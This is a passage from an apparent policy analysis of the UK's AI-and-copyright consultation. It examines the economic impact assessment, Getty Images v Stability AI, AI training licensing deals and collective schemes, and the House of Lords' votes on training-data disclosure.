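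The developers' forecast implies something close to what creators had been saying about consent. If most material would become unavailable as soon as opting out was easy, most of it belongs to people, or sits on platforms, that would refuse when given a simple choice. Developers could answer that platforms would make many of those choices for their users, or that people refuse when they lose nothing by refusing and would accept a modest fee. Either may be true, but both are arguments for offering people payment, and OpenAI was asking for an exception without it.

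Given the two forecasts, ministers also had little chance of rescuing the plan by improving it. Better tools for reserving rights would have moved the outcome from the first column towards the second or third, depending on who used them. Creators who objected only to the paperwork might have accepted the plan. But each improvement would have given developers more reason to oppose it, unless the additional reservations came mainly from owners whose work they were willing to pay for.

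## Would the exception have brought AI training to the UK?

Ministers wanted option 3, the opt-out exception, partly because they thought some developers training AI abroad would move to Britain if they could copy works whose owners had not objected. They expected this to bring investment and put more of the copying under UK law.

Copyright probably keeps some AI training out of the UK, but the exception might not have brought that training in, because training also takes enormous amounts of electricity and computing power.

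### Where developers train, and why

In its March 2026 economic impact assessment, the UK Government said it knew of no frontier foundation models, the most capable general-purpose models, being trained in UK data centres. Google DeepMind is based in the UK but has trained its frontier models abroad. Much of model development is research and engineering that involves little copying of anyone's work. People in the UK already do some of this research and engineering, which added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. A company can employ researchers in London and train its models in the United States without any change to UK law.

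It is less clear what Britain would gain if the training moved too. In the report that accompanied the assessment, the UK Government questioned how much investment copyright reform would secure and how much that investment would benefit the country.

According to figures the assessment also cites from the research group Epoch AI, UK companies produced about 11% of "notable" AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably a barrier, but said a shortage of computing power and high energy costs might also explain the decline. Copyright can hardly explain it alone, since the main change to the relevant law in those years, the 2014 exception for non-commercial research, loosened it. The law may have mattered more as models began to need far more data.

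Other evidence also suggests that copyright is a fairly small part of the decision about where to train AI. The main costs of training are research staff, hardware and energy, which an exception would not reduce. About a third of UK AI start-ups told the industry group Tech Nation that they were considering moving abroad. Over 25% gave better funding and a larger market as reasons, while just over 10% mentioned regulation of any kind. The UK's AI sector more than doubled its output between 2023 and 2024 under the existing copyright law.

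Even with cheap power and plenty of chips, a company could not lawfully train a competitive general-purpose model in the UK if it had to copy billions of works without licences. Some kind of exception may have been necessary to attract that training, but it would not have been enough on its own.

### The competition abroad

Singapore's exception is the closest model for option 2, the broad exception. Developers there may mine works they have lawful access to, and right holders cannot opt out. Japan also has a wide exception, but it does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. A Japanese court could therefore rule against a developer whose model damages the market for the works it was trained on.

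In the United States, developers rely on fair use, but court rulings have been mixed. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that the training at issue in authors' lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta was fair use. But the judge in *Bartz v Anthropic* ruled against the company over the pirated books it had downloaded and kept. The judge in *Kadrey v Meta* said the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances.

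TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports a later ruling that the developer Ross could not rely on fair use when it trained a legal research system on another company's editorial work. Ross's system answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, so the ruling is only a partial guide for models that generate new text or images.

In late 2026 American law was therefore more permissive than British law but far from settled, which made the government's prediction hard to test. Option 3 could not compete with fair use if developers kept winning in court, because it let copyright owners refuse and fair use does not. If developers began losing, a British exception with an opt-out might look attractive.

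### The firms that already train in Britain

The argument for an exception is stronger for British firms that fine-tune existing models. Suppose a five-person company in Leeds downloads an American model and wants to adapt it to answer questions about old houses, using copies of a few thousand web pages on damp, roofing and sash windows. It can't easily move its work to California, and it can't afford to negotiate with the owner of every page. An exception would let it use the pages whose owners hadn't reserved their rights.

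According to the UK Government, 70% of British AI companies have fewer than ten employees and about 6% are large. UK universities, healthcare organisations and research companies also develop many specialised models.

Officials nevertheless could not say how much copyright holds these firms back. Many already license their material or use data they own. Others need material that an exception would not give them. A firm that wants a model to summarise patients' scans, for example, needs hospital records, which a right to mine open web pages would not provide. The government concluded that it was "uncertain" whether option 3 would remove constraints on fine-tuning and building specialised models.

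Ministers had mostly talked about bringing large developers to the UK. The exception might have done more for the company in Leeds, which already trained its models in the UK, but nobody had measured the benefit.

### The economic impact assessment

Section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to assess the economic impact of all four options. The government published its assessment on 18 March 2026. It considered copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including individuals and small firms in each group.

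Officials compared the options with two versions of a future in which UK law stayed the same. In one, developers continue to train in permissive countries and pay for few works on the open web. In the other, court rulings, foreign laws or better technical barriers make them pay for more. Officials then reasoned about what each option would change, but they did not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option or choose a preferred one.

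Their main findings were:

| Option | Training and developing AI in the UK | Use of AI | Creative industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Competitive general-purpose training unlikely; fine-tuning perhaps held back | Keeps growing; copyright probably deters few businesses | Uncertain |
| 1: licences in all cases | No frontier training; higher costs, and some firms may leave | More trust in models, but perhaps fewer or dearer ones | May gain, unless developers withdraw |
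| 2: broad exception | The most helpful option; a British frontier model possible "in theory" | May grow | Probably some harm |
| 3: exception with opt-out | More attractive than today, less so than option 2; possibly still no frontier training | May grow | Could gain or lose |

Officials valued the creative industries at £146 billion in 2024, measured by gross value added (the value a sector adds to the economy), and the AI sector at about £12 billion. They projected that the AI sector would be worth £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030, assuming that it would grow by 10% to 40% a year, as earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones had. They also used estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to calculate that the use of AI across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030.

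None of these figures is an estimate of the effects of copyright reform. The two sectors also overlap, because £62 billion of the creative industries' £146 billion comes from software and computer services, which include much of the AI sector. So it makes little sense to treat £146 billion as creators' stake in the reform and £12 billion as developers'.

Even a 1% change in the benefits of AI use would be worth between £550 million and £1.4 billion in 2030. But officials had no evidence on whether any of the options would change those benefits by 1%, by 5% or not at all. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, around 1% of businesses said copyright risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

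The assessment is most useful on how the options depend on other countries. If American courts continue to allow unlicensed training, a British exception changes little for large developers, because they can already train in the United States. If those courts start to require licences, the exception could bring more training to the UK, but right holders would also have more to lose, because developers could train there to avoid paying for licences they would otherwise need. The exception was therefore likely to attract the most investment in the circumstances where creators would lose the most from it. This seriously weakens ministers' claim that option 3 would be good for both sides.

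Officials also described a worst case for option 3, in which small British developers struggle with the cost of checking opt-outs and cannot get enough data, while global companies continue to train abroad.

Officials could not estimate how many works owners would reserve, what licences would cost compared with developers' British revenues, or how much copyright affects fine-tuning. They also could not predict whether training on more computer-generated data would reduce developers' need for human works. The government sensibly commissioned further research, including a framework for quantifying the effects of reform, but fifteen months earlier officials had rated option 3's overall effect as positive without any such figures.

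### Outside studies and who paid for them

Several outside studies address the investment argument, and companies or trade bodies with a stake in the result paid for some of them. The UK Government cites research presented by CCIA, a technology trade association, which found that countries with flexible copyright rules had more AI investment than comparable economies. Officials added that this did not show that the rules caused the investment. Research for CCIA also suggested that keeping the law as it was would limit future investment in the UK, but it relied on a survey of developers and investors, who had an interest in saying so.

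A survey that Microsoft commissioned from the consultancy Public First found that 19% of UK firms carried out some kind of data mining, and that 74% of those considered access to outside data essential. Of the firms mining data, 39% said legal risks were a barrier to using more AI. The survey did not separate copyright from other legal risks, such as data protection.

ACT, a trade body for small technology firms, reported that nearly 60% of developers in the UK and EU had delayed launches and that more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations. Officials could not tell how much of this, if any, was due to copyright.

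The assessment names no funders for the academic studies it cites. Palmedo (2017) found that technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development than those in countries with stricter rules. Peukert (2025) linked broader copyright exceptions to more AI patents and more new AI organisations. Both results give the government's prediction some support, but they are correlations, and countries with fair use may differ in many other ways, such as the supply of venture capital. Palmedo's study also predates today's generative models, and neither study is about an exception with an opt-out.

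Other academics have studied how copyright rules affect the supply of new works. In Yang and Zhang's theoretical model, weaker copyright improves AI models when existing data is plentiful, but when data is scarce, people create less and later progress slows. Goldberg and Lam (2025) likewise suggest that very permissive rules could reduce the supply of human-made works that developers will need. On this view, a country that weakened copyright could attract more AI training in the short run but leave developers with fewer useful new works to train on later.

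There is some evidence that looser copyright goes with more AI activity, but almost none that the proposed exception would have moved much of it to Britain.

### Models trained abroad and used in Britain

Training done abroad falls outside UK copyright law. The government asked how it could encourage developers to train models in the UK under UK law (question 24) and whether the copyright status of models trained elsewhere needed clarification (question 25).

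Option 3 contained no copyright rule for models trained abroad. An American developer could have trained at home, ignored British opt-outs and still sold its model in the UK, while a company training in Leeds would have had to respect every valid opt-out. That would have given companies a reason to train abroad, at least if they expected to win their fair use cases.

The existing rules on secondary infringement, which cover imports, are a possible answer. Suppose a factory abroad prints unauthorised copies of a British novel, and a wholesaler brings them into the UK. Under section 27(3) of the CDPA, the books are infringing copies if printing them in the UK would have infringed copyright. The wholesaler is liable if it knew this or had reason to believe it. Getty Images tried to persuade the High Court to treat an AI model the same way.

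### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty licenses photographs and other images to customers such as newspapers and advertisers. Stability AI, a company incorporated in England, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION's largest dataset. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Limited*, says Getty alleged that 7.3 million of its images were used to train the first version of the model and 4.4 million to train the second.

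Getty sued Stability in January 2023. It initially claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by copying Getty's pictures for training, and that the model's output sometimes reproduced them. These were the claims that most creators cared about. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty had dropped both by the end of the trial in June 2025. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Stability had used Amazon servers abroad to download the images from LAION's links, store them and feed them to the model. Getty dropped the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the infringing images. It dropped a claim based on database rights along with the other two.

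So the court never decided whether training on Getty's pictures in the UK would have been lawful. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, dismissed the abandoned claims at a hearing on 16 December 2025, recorded in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She had the order explain that Getty had pursued the claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on them.

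The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that people had imported by downloading it. Stability argued that an import had to be a physical object. The judge held that an "article" could be electronic, since authors would otherwise lose protection when people made and dealt in purely electronic copies. British users had downloaded the model many times, perhaps millions, and each download counted as an import.

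But she decided that the model was not an infringing copy. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, but argued that this didn't matter, because the test in section 27(3) is how an article was made, and making this one had involved copying without permission. Stability replied that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy. The judge relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which had been an infringing copy only for the short time it held a copy. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held one, and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learnt in training.

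Getty also argued that Stability's reading would let companies infringe abroad and bring the benefits into the UK. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that was not an infringing copy. That answer is weak because it assumes the point in dispute, which was whether the model was an infringing copy. Her reading of the word "copy" is more convincing, because learning from pirated works does not by itself make what is produced later a pirated copy.

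Getty did win part of its separate trade mark claim, about generated images that carried its watermarks. *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the court regarded Stability as the overall winner so far. Each side had spent more than £7 million (Hersey, 2025), and few illustrators could afford even 1% of that.

The judge allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement, calling it a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in early November 2026 that Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal that week (*Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December. Getty's parallel lawsuit against Stability in the United States was continuing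 in late 2025 (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’ that fails to create*).

The appeal could still produce an answer about training. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* explains that if the judges accept Getty's reading of section 27(3), they must consider whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright, which is close to the question Getty had to abandon. The firm notes that Getty offered no evidence that the model had memorised its works. A claimant with such evidence might succeed in a claim over another model even if Getty loses.

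A victory for Getty would help creators less than they might hope. Getty accepted that people who use a model through a website import nothing, because the model stays on a server abroad. The High Court held that secondary infringement could never apply to such a service, however "infringing copy" is defined. Most people use chatbots and image generators this way. The import rules would cover models that people download, including the one that the company in Leeds wants to fine-tune, and the company might count as an importer. They would not cover a large American developer that kept its model on its own servers.

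### Making foreign models follow British rules

Under option 1, the government could have closed this gap either by changing the law on importing infringing copies or by requiring any model on the UK market to comply with UK copyright and transparency rules, wherever the developer had trained it. The High Court's ruling on hosted services makes the second approach look much better, unless Parliament also redefined what counts as an import.

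The best argument for such a rule is fairness between competitors. A British start-up must get permission to copy a photograph in Leeds, while its larger competitor can copy the same photograph in Virginia and sell the resulting service to the start-up's customers. A common rule would remove that advantage. It would also let right holders enforce their rights even when the training took place outside Britain.

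The objection is that some developers would rather leave the UK. The UK Government points out that Meta cancelled the release of a leading Llama model in the EU in 2024, complaining of unpredictable regulation. If they left, British firms that build on foreign models would lose access to those models, and other businesses might have to use weaker tools. Creative businesses would also be affected. In December 2025, 43% of them used AI, compared with 25% of all UK businesses, although the figure was 12% in music, performing and visual arts.

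Leading developers have not left the EU over its transparency rules, which is good evidence that a similar disclosure duty would not drive them out of Britain. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a duty to license all training material, because licensing would cost far more and Britain is a smaller market.

A developer's decision whether to stay in the UK would depend on what it earned there, what compliance cost and what other countries required. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes £200 million a year in profit from British customers and trains one new model a year. UK copyright also protects most foreign works, so the company would have to pay American and French publishers as well as British ones. If licences for the whole training set cost £1 billion, the company would lose £800 million a year by staying. But if the United States and the EU required the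 same licences, it would have to pay the £1 billion anyway, and leaving Britain would cost it £200 million.

Nobody knows how much it would cost to license all the material used to train AI. The government compared the worldwide market for AI training datasets, about £2.2 billion, with total AI investment of about £197 billion in 2024. That suggests data accounts for only around 1% of costs, but developers currently take much of their material without paying, so the comparison doesn't show that licensing everything would be cheap. One think tank, the Centre for British Progress, predicted that full licensing would badly damage the use of AI in the UK, while another, the Social Market Foundation, expected AI use to grow quickly whatever the UK decided on copyright.

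A narrower rule requiring companies that sell models in the UK to disclose their sources and crawlers would carry less risk. Parliament could adopt it whether or not it also made them buy licences for training abroad. Large developers already disclose much of this information for the EU.

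## Would reserving rights have earned creators licence fees?

Opting out would only have preserved a right that owners already had. Ministers predicted that AI developers would pay for works whose owners had opted out, but licence income would have risen only if option 3 brought more customers to the UK or if its disclosure rules made it harder for developers to avoid paying.

The exception would also have lowered the price of many licences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a building magazine's articles would add £30,000 to the profits of the company in Leeds that wants to adapt a model to answer questions about old houses. If the company obeys existing law and cannot find the owners of any other useful pages, the magazine can charge up to £30,000. Under option 3, the company could copy unreserved web pages for free and make £24,000 from them. The magazine's articles would then add only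 another £6,000, so the magazine would need more than five such customers to earn more than £30,000.

That comparison makes existing law look better for the magazine than it is, because a company that ignores the law pays the magazine nothing. If the disclosure rules had made such companies pay £6,000 each, the magazine would have gained.

### From reservation to payment

The illustrator who drew the fox in a raincoat might have earned no licence fee even if she had reserved her rights. A developer could have trained its model abroad or used another artist's picture of a fox. If it did want hers, finding her and agreeing a contract might have cost more in staff time than the picture was worth. She could hardly have threatened to sue, because a lawsuit would have been expensive. And if she had drawn the fox for a publisher and signed over the copyright, the publisher would have collected the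 fee.

Some owners have sold access to their content after restricting it. The UK government gives the example of Reddit, the discussion site, which stopped letting crawlers scrape it without authorisation and signed major deals with OpenAI and Google. But Reddit has an enormous archive that developers can't easily replace, technical means of keeping them out, and the money to sue those that get in anyway. The deals also pay Reddit, although its users wrote the posts.

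News publishers have tried to do something similar through contracts. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, describes "search-only" terms that publishers add to their websites so they can invoice AI companies for other uses and sue those that don't pay. A publisher would still have to identify who had scraped its site and persuade a judge that the company had accepted terms that perhaps only its software had accessed.

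### What developers have bought

Contracts are private, so most information about the market comes from announcements. CREATe, the Glasgow copyright centre, analysed the deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers made 68% of them, image companies 14%, academic publishers 7% and others the remaining 11%. The most frequent buyers were OpenAI and Perplexity. Companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon bought less often, possibly because they could mine their own platforms.

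Fourteen of the 2024 deals involved a content provider with a British parent company, all in news or academic publishing. British companies could therefore sell licences without an opt-out exception, though a count of announcements cannot show how many others tried and failed.

The reported sums vary widely. Smaller news deals brought in around £4 million a year, while OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Times and The Sun, was worth an estimated £40 million a year. News Corp has since agreed to let Meta use its content for up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). Amazon's deal with Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, bases payment on use. Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, build on its existing partnerships and do not mention licensing.

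The UK government says that many of these companies' deals give access to restricted or privately held works. Other deals let a chatbot look up current articles. Many of the companies are therefore paying for something other than permission to train on open web pages. Enders Analysis' *AI product evolution* says publishers have the most bargaining power when they sell up-to-date material, but warns that not all of them will see a substantial return. A developer that wants its chatbot to have the latest election results has to keep paying for news, but one that has already copied the illustrator's fox has little reason to come back to the illustrator.

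Academic publishers have been selling mining rights the longest. The Publishers Association says UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial data mining licences in 2021, before the AI training deals began. In 2025 it told the government that it expected the figure to have grown substantially. The government thought the £335 million might reflect many small purchases by commercial research organisations.

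The 2021 figure of £335 million is hard to compare with later ones. Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher, reportedly made at least $10 million from one AI deal, and the American publisher Wiley $21–23 million from several. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* puts Wiley's AI revenue at $49 million in its 2026 financial year, up 23%, and at more than $110 million in total. The $49 million was 3% of Wiley's revenue that year. If one of the world's largest academic publishers earns only $49 million from AI in a good year, the £335 million probably counts something broader, perhaps including subscriptions that come with mining rights.

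Whatever the figure includes, publishers earned the money under a law that already required commercial users to get permission. It is therefore evidence that the existing rule could support a licensing market, but weak evidence of what an opt-out would add.

In March 2026 the Publishers Association published its own study of the market, *Content Superpower*. Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection* reports the study's finding that every major academic publisher in the UK should be licensing to AI companies by the end of 2026. The study also forecast that the number of publishers in the market would almost double during the year, according to CEPIC's *Content Superpower* (2026). The association used these findings to argue against any exception, so it had a reason to describe the market as healthy.

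It also complained that the consultation was holding the market back, which is plausible, because a developer that expects to copy works for free next year has good reason not to sign a contract this year. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), a law firm's review, suggests that uncertainty about the government's plans may have stifled licensing. If so, the plan may have cost right holders some income before it became law, though nobody has measured how much.

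### Music and film

The large music deals have mostly followed lawsuits. Universal and Warner both settled with Udio, which makes a song generator, and then granted it licences. Warner also settled with Suno, a competitor. CMS's *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025) says Suno will be able to offer users the voices, names and compositions of Warner artists who choose to take part. Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels, has signed with Udio and with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company.

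A record label can sue over thousands of recordings at once, and a settlement ends the lawsuit and gives the developer access to the label's catalogue. This supports part of ministers' prediction, because the labels' right to refuse led to payment once they enforced it. But they enforced ordinary copyright, not a reservation, and an exception would have removed the threat of a lawsuit over training in the UK on any recording they had not reserved.

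In the best-known film deal, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator, Sora, and to take a $1 billion stake in the company. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the two companies began winding down the partnership. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares) and involved no cash licence fee. Lewis Silkin still calls it a "proof of concept". The deal showed that the two companies could agree terms, but it is a poor guide to the fees that a film studio, let alone an animator, can expect.

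Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which manages collective licensing for publishers, reports a larger total of $3.2 billion in known revenue from licensing data for AI since 2023 (*IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, 2026). Demand is strongest for news, academic journals, medical literature, reference works and material in less common languages, a list that does not include novels or illustrations.

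### Who gets the money

The publisher HarperCollins reportedly asked authors whether it could license their books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. A novelist with four books would get $2,500 if the developer licensed one of them and $10,000 if it licensed them all. An agent on a 15% commission would take $375 of the $2,500, leaving the novelist $2,125.

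HarperCollins asked its authors first, which gave them a real choice, but others may not have one. Academics often sign away their copyright when they publish in a journal, so the journal's owner can license their articles without asking them. In other cases, the outcome depends on whether a contract written in 1998 covers a use nobody had thought of. The Council of Music Makers, which represents music creators, wanted consent to be "explicit, specific and meaningful", and objected to companies inferring it from "generic terms in old agreements".

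Under option 3, an author who had kept her copyright could have stopped the free use of her novel, but the plan contained no rule for how a publisher should divide the fee if it later sold a licence. The plan also would not have helped a photographer who had assigned all her rights to an agency, because she would have had none left to reserve.

CREATe found that income from the new deals "does not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers". The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* cites a 2024 CREATe study in which 93% of freelance journalists had never received income from platform licensing deals. Those deals are not necessarily about AI, but they involve many of the same publishers, and AI money seems unlikely to reach freelancers more easily.

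Most individual creators have had no licensing offer. Groups that represent them told the government that creators could not license their works to AI companies at all. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns on AI and copyright, told peers that there had been "at least 30 massive deals" before 2025, and many more that the press had not reported. Reema Selhi, of a society that collects royalties for visual artists, told the same inquiry that the market was not giving value back to creative right holders "yet". The two accounts are compatible, because large rights holders can sign many deals while individual creators get none.

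The government's explanation is that large right holders can offer big catalogues, keep crawlers out and afford to sue. Technology companies gave another reason: any single work adds so little to a model that its owner could expect only a tiny payment. They are probably right about single works, which makes negotiating picture by picture hopeless. But the pictures could still be valuable together, since a billion of them at a tenth of a penny each would come to £1 million.

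Larger sellers have problems too. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* finds that most publishers can't get direct deals, and that those who do are "negotiating blind", because they can't see how often an AI company uses their articles or what it earns from them. Publishers with deals have also kept losing the visits that AI products used to send them, so a licence fee may only replace lost income.

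### One licence for many owners

Collective licensing is usually used when there are too many owners to deal with one at a time. A collective management organisation sells one licence for all its members' works and shares out the fees. In 2024–25 such organisations represented more than 600,000 right holders in the UK and paid them over £2.5 billion, mostly from older uses such as photocopying, broadcasting and music in shops.

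The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses the copying of text, has been preparing a licence for generative AI. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) announced in April 2025 that the licence would cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, and would give an opportunity to right holders who could not negotiate their own deals. The CLA planned to launch it between July and September 2025.

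It missed that date. In March 2026 PLS began asking publishers to opt in (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). The CLA had built an online store where licensed companies could get the content, but it had only begun early discussions with AI companies. After the government's report that month, the law firm Proskauer wrote that no collective licence for AI training was yet operational in the UK. In the autumn PLS was still describing collective licensing as "a possible route" for publishers. No AI company appears to have bought the licence by early December.

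Tom West, the head of PLS, gave three reasons why the large AI companies would buy licences. Publishers are blocking more crawlers, so good material is getting scarcer. Lawsuits make a licence look quicker and safer than going to court. And AI companies need people to keep writing, or the web will fill up with "crap". His second reason depends on the law staying strict. An exception would have given developers the legal safety that PLS hoped to sell, for free, wherever nobody had reserved the rights.

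The CLA's licence covers text, so the fox picture would need another scheme. A broad licence also splits its fee among many people. If a picture licence sold for £1 million and the money were split equally among 100,000 illustrators (invented figures again), each would get £10 before administrative costs. The BPI, which represents record labels, said that collective licensing earned only a fraction of what direct deals did, and called direct licensing "emphatically the best way to create value". That is true for a label with a famous catalogue, but an illustrator who will never get a direct offer loses nothing by accepting £10.

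Developers also had doubts about collective licensing. Anthropic said collective schemes could reduce the cost of making deals but raised many practical problems. Meta warned that pressure to use them would make the UK "highly unattractive for AI developers". Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that licensing works only for large, concentrated right holders and cannot supply the amount of data that the leading language models need. He is probably right about general-purpose models, because much of the web belongs to people who have not joined a collecting society and are unlikely to. The objection is weaker for the company in Leeds, which needs only a few thousand pages on one subject.

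UK law provides a way to license work from some of those missing owners. With the government's approval, an organisation that already represents a significant number of right holders can sell an extended collective licence, which also covers right holders who have not joined, unless they opt out. Like option 3, this treats silence as permission, but the developer has to pay. It would suit owners who have forgotten about their work, such as an amateur who posted photographs of fungi in 2009. No such scheme operates in the UK for any kind of work, and one for AI would first need an ordinary collective licence that developers were willing to buy.

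Licensing has made more progress elsewhere. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) lists CCC, an American licensing body, as already offering a voluntary collective licence for AI training. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which covers publishers' content used in AI search (Guaglione, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). A publisher's payment depends on how much of its content an AI product uses and whether the product credits it (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). A payment for each use is much easier to calculate in search than in training, because nobody can say how much one article in the training data contributed to an answer.

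In February 2026, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News, The Telegraph and the BBC formed SPUR, a coalition to agree standards for licensing. It does not sell licences or set prices. The New York Times had joined by October, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026).

### Should the state set the terms?

In questions 12 to 16, the government asked whether licensing practice met creators' needs and whether it should encourage good practice or particular kinds of licence. Creative businesses and AI companies broadly agreed that ministers should not legislate on licensing. UK Music called voluntary licensing "a proven model". The British Copyright Council saw no direct role for the government beyond encouraging developers to take licences, and techUK wanted an "industry-led approach".

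They agreed for opposite reasons. Right holders wanted to set their own prices and thought developers would have to pay them if the government made training data transparent. Many technology companies wanted to use material on the open web without licences. The Startup Coalition and the Open Source Alliance feared that licensing would favour large companies and create "walled gardens" of knowledge. Some libraries and researchers added that many scientists would rather share their articles freely than sell them.

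A minority wanted the law to guarantee payment in some form. A research centre at Bournemouth University suggested a levy on AI companies that would go to creators. The Musicians' Union, CREATe and the British Equity Collecting Society preferred a right to equitable remuneration, which gives creators a fair share of the money even after they transfer their other rights. Performers already have this right when somebody broadcasts a recording or plays it in public. The Alliance for IP, Creative UK and Animation UK proposed tax credits for developers that bought licences or showed they complied with copyright law.

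Of these proposals, equitable remuneration deals most directly with the problem of contracts. Even if the novelist had signed all her rights over to her publisher, she would still be owed a share of whatever the publisher earned from AI. But it would not help the illustrator whose work no developer has licensed, because there would be no income to share.

A levy would pay her, and it could also cover models trained abroad if Parliament based it on UK sales. But the amount might disappoint her. A levy that raised £50 million (another invented figure), split equally among the 600,000 right holders whom collecting societies represent, would pay each about £83. She would still be unable to refuse training on her work unless the levy left her existing rights intact. A small payment would not address the objection of creators who opposed the training itself.

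In late 2025 India's government consulted on a statutory licence for AI developers. They would not need permission to use copyright content they had lawfully obtained, but they would have to pay a rate that a government-appointed committee considered fair. Payment would start once they had commercialised the trained system, and they would also have to disclose their datasets. A start-up would pay nothing before it had a product, but creators would bear part of the risk that the product failed.

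An Indian court may since have weakened the case for paying licence fees. In the Creative Commons presentation *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, Hollich (2026) says the court in ANI Media's lawsuit against OpenAI found that training is fair dealing, an exception to copyright. If that finding stands, developers in India will need a licence only if legislators change the law.

In March 2026 the UK government said it knew of no country with a statutory licence for AI training. It thought right holders should be "fairly remunerated" but did not see enough evidence to justify intervening in the market.

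### Has the EU's opt-out produced licences?

The EU is the obvious place to test ministers' prediction, because its member states had to introduce an opt-out exception by June 2021. European publishers have sold licences since then, including two that Digiday lists from early 2025. Mistral, a French AI company, bought access to the 2,300 stories that the news agency AFP produces each day, and OpenAI made a deal with the Norwegian publisher Schibsted to use and cite its news in AI summaries. Sag reports that the German publisher Axel Springer also has a deal. Collecting societies in the Nordic countries have begun to license works for AI too, and *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether they comply with EU law when they do.

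None of this shows that the opt-out was the cause. The two deals from 2025 were mainly about supplying current news to a chatbot. AI companies signed similar contracts in the United States, which has no statutory opt-out, and in Britain, which has no commercial exception to opt out of. CREATe saw a worldwide move towards licensing "regardless of the UK's policy choices". Isolating the effect of the EU's rule would require comparing what similar publishers earned with and without it, but the contracts needed for that comparison are secret.

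Other Europeans reserved their rights or relied on copyright and went to court. GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics, and Tobitt lists a lawsuit that a Danish media body brought against the same company. These cases may lead to payment, as the music lawsuits in America did. So far they suggest that a European right holder who wants to be paid still needs the means to sue.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) praises the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise but says no rule can maximise what both sides get. Easier access to training data, he writes, "results in smaller direct benefits for data owners, and vice versa". Because Meta wants easier access, this admission is stronger evidence than it would be from a publisher. The magazine's £6,000 reflects the same trade-off.

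Australia may soon provide another test. In March 2026 the UK government described Australia as choosing between voluntary licensing and a new collective scheme. According to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026), by October Australia was considering an opt-out for commercial AI training, and all 23 of the alliance's member organisations in Britain had signed a letter urging it not to.

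## What did the government do with the answers?

On 28 January 2025, four weeks before the consultation closed, the House of Lords voted to make AI developers disclose what they had copied.

### The fight over the data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a government bill that mostly dealt with subjects such as digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, wanted to add rules on AI to it. Her first amendments would have required AI developers to identify their crawlers, reveal which works they had used and follow UK copyright law even if they trained their models abroad. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, would have enforced the rules. Peers passed the amendments by 145 votes to 126, and MPs removed them in committee in March.

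In May Kidron returned with a narrower amendment, which would have required ministers to write regulations making developers tell copyright owners what had gone into their models. Peers backed it by 272 to 125 on 12 May. MPs rejected it by 297 to 168 two days later, with ministers relying on the Commons' right to refuse Lords amendments that involve public spending. Kidron reworded it to meet that objection, and peers backed the new wording by 289 to 118 on 19 May. MPs rejected it by 195 to 124 on 22 May. Peers voted for disclosure again on 2 June, by 242 to 116.

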